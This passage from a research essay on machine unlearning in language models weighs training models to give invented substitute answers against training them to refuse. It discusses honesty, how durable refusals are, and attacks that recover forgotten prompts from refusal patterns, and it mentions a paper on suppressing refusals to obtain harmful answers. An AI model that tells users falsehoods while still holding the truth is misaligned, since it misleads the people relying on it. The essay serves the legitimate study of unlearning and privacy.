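Even if a coherent story replaced the true belief without side effects, the model would still tell its users something false. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlearners Can Lie* that this makes such unlearning dishonest. Under their definition of honest unlearning, the model must stay useful and honest about what it keeps. It must also really lose the forgotten knowledge, admit that it doesn't know, and give the same response when someone rephrases or repeats the question. Inventing a substitute violates this definition, and they argue that it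 misleads users more than admitting uncertainty does.

Their example of the danger is Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. A model that had unlearned this with RMU, which disrupts internal activity, made up a description of the drug that would be worse for a patient than no answer.

Gu and colleagues tested nine methods on hazardous biology questions, but none of the methods trains on false substitutes, and they report no experiment with users. Their case against substitution therefore rests on their definition. They add that substitution depends on swapping names and so doesn't naturally extend to broad subjects like hazardous biology. This is too strong, since Deeb and Roger's random wrong answers lowered accuracy on hazardous questions without swapping names.

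Their experiments are more informative about refusals. One method trained a model to say "I don't know", but the model still got many of the same questions right when they were multiple-choice. To test whether refusals lasted, they asked a follow-up question after each one. If $RR$ is the share of questions that the model refuses at first, and $q$ is the share of those it refuses again, then the share that it refuses both times is

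$$RR_2=RR\times q$$

An RMU model with added "I don't know" training refused 63% of the forgotten questions at first, but refused only about 41% of those again, so $RR_2$, the share refused both times, was 26%. The paper's own method, ReVa, starts from a model unlearned with RMU and moves its internal activity on forgotten topics towards the pattern it shows when refusing. The resulting model refused 61% at first and 45% both times. When ReVa started from a model unlearned with a different method, the rate fell only from 64% to 63%.

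Refusals can also appear without refusal training. Sun and colleagues trained a model to give equal probability to every option in multiple-choice questions about the people it was meant to forget. It then declined 93% of ordinary questions about them, and its multiple-choice accuracy was close to chance. However, they had chosen the learning rate so that the model would refuse, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% on related questions it should still have been able to answer.

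Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of honesty: saying what you believe, and not misleading others. A person who sincerely repeats a false story isn't lying but still misleads the listener. Similarly, a model with a fully implanted belief may be sincere when it says Harry attended Ilvermorny, but its users will still be misinformed. For a user who wants facts, the wrong answer matters more than the model's sincerity.

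"I don't know" can also be false. Deeb and Roger found that RMU models recovered most of their hazardous knowledge after retraining on other facts, so when an RMU model outputs "I don't know", the answer may well still be in its weights. Gu and colleagues did not run relearning tests. A false "I don't know" does less harm than a made-up fact because it gives the user nothing false to act on. A reply such as "I can't discuss that" is true whether or not the knowledge remains.

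### What a refusal can reveal

The main reply to Gu and colleagues is that a model that consistently refuses certain questions shows outsiders which data it has unlearned, as Li, Chen and Ding argue in *CiPO*. They cite *Don't Say No* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which is about getting models to answer harmful requests by suppressing refusals. Judging by its title, that paper is weak support for a claim about unlearning.

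Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) have since provided better evidence in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*. They showed that refusals alone can be enough to identify a forgotten subject and recover most of the questions the model was trained not to answer. They give the example of a medical assistant trained to forget that a certain patient receives HIV treatment. Even if the assistant never mentions the treatment, it discloses the connection if it refuses only that question about only that patient. A company's confidential plan to buy another could leak in the same way.

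Au and colleagues tested no method that uses false answers, so their results don't show that such answers hide a deletion any better. Sun and colleagues found clear traces after unlearning with false answers. The model answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question about a forgotten person, including whether he was born in towns where he wasn't. On multiple-choice questions, it gave the false answers it was trained on an average probability of 0.29, up from 0.03 before unlearning. Someone with a list of candidate answers could use this to guess which ones the developer had made up.

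Suppressing text also leaves evidence that it was in the training data. *MUSE* (2024) tested eight unlearning methods and found such evidence with most of them. Some removed too little, so the text was still more predictable to the model than text it had never seen, while others removed too much and made it less predictable than unseen text.

### A request to delete a private fact

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the model refuses similar questions about other people. By Bayes' rule, a refusal multiplies the odds that someone deleted the fact by

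$$\frac{P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{deleted})}{P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{not deleted})}$$

Suppose the model refuses 95% of the time after a deletion. If it refuses the same kind of question for only 5% of other people, one refusal multiplies the odds that there was a deletion by 19. If it refuses for 90% of other people, one refusal multiplies those odds by only about 1.06.

The leak that Au and colleagues describe depends on the refusal being unusual. Refusing to discuss an ordinary person's medical history should therefore be safe, provided the model declines to discuss almost anyone's. A company could ensure this by training the model to refuse such questions about everyone, including people who never asked for deletion.

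A false answer would be a poor substitute here. If the model says someone was treated for alcoholism instead of HIV, it hides the real diagnosis by spreading a false and possibly damaging one. The EU's data protection law also requires personal data to be accurate, so a company that responds to a deletion request by making its model give an invented diagnosis may create a new legal problem.

The argument for false answers is stronger for public figures. If a model discusses an actor's schools, films and marriages but refuses to name one former employer, the refusal draws attention to that employer. A plausible wrong name would be less conspicuous, as long as the model gave the same one each time and the user couldn't easily check it. But more people ask about famous actors, so the false name would also mislead more people. A vague true answer that leaves out the employer might be better than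 either, although none of the main anti-sample methods trains models to give one.

### Dangerous knowledge

The argument that refusals reveal deletions is much weaker when the deleted material is instructions for making a biological weapon. Everyone expects a responsible developer to block them, so a user learns little from a refusal. A refusal could reveal which technique the developer considers dangerous, but refusing the whole subject would hide that.

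The argument for false answers is that they could mislead an attacker, but the attacker could check them against other sources. They would also mislead a doctor or a biosafety officer with a legitimate question. Wrong instructions for handling dangerous material might cause an accident, while a refusal that gives a reason, as in Liao and colleagues' method, can direct a legitimate user to safer information.

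Much hazardous knowledge rests on basic biology and chemistry, and Slocum and colleagues found that false claims contradicting basic science were the hardest to implant. Training on such claims is also most likely to produce a model that states a falsehood while still representing the truth, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues associate with misalignment. Deeb and Roger's random wrong answers would be good for testing this, since they contradict what the model knows about hazardous biology and come with no supporting story.
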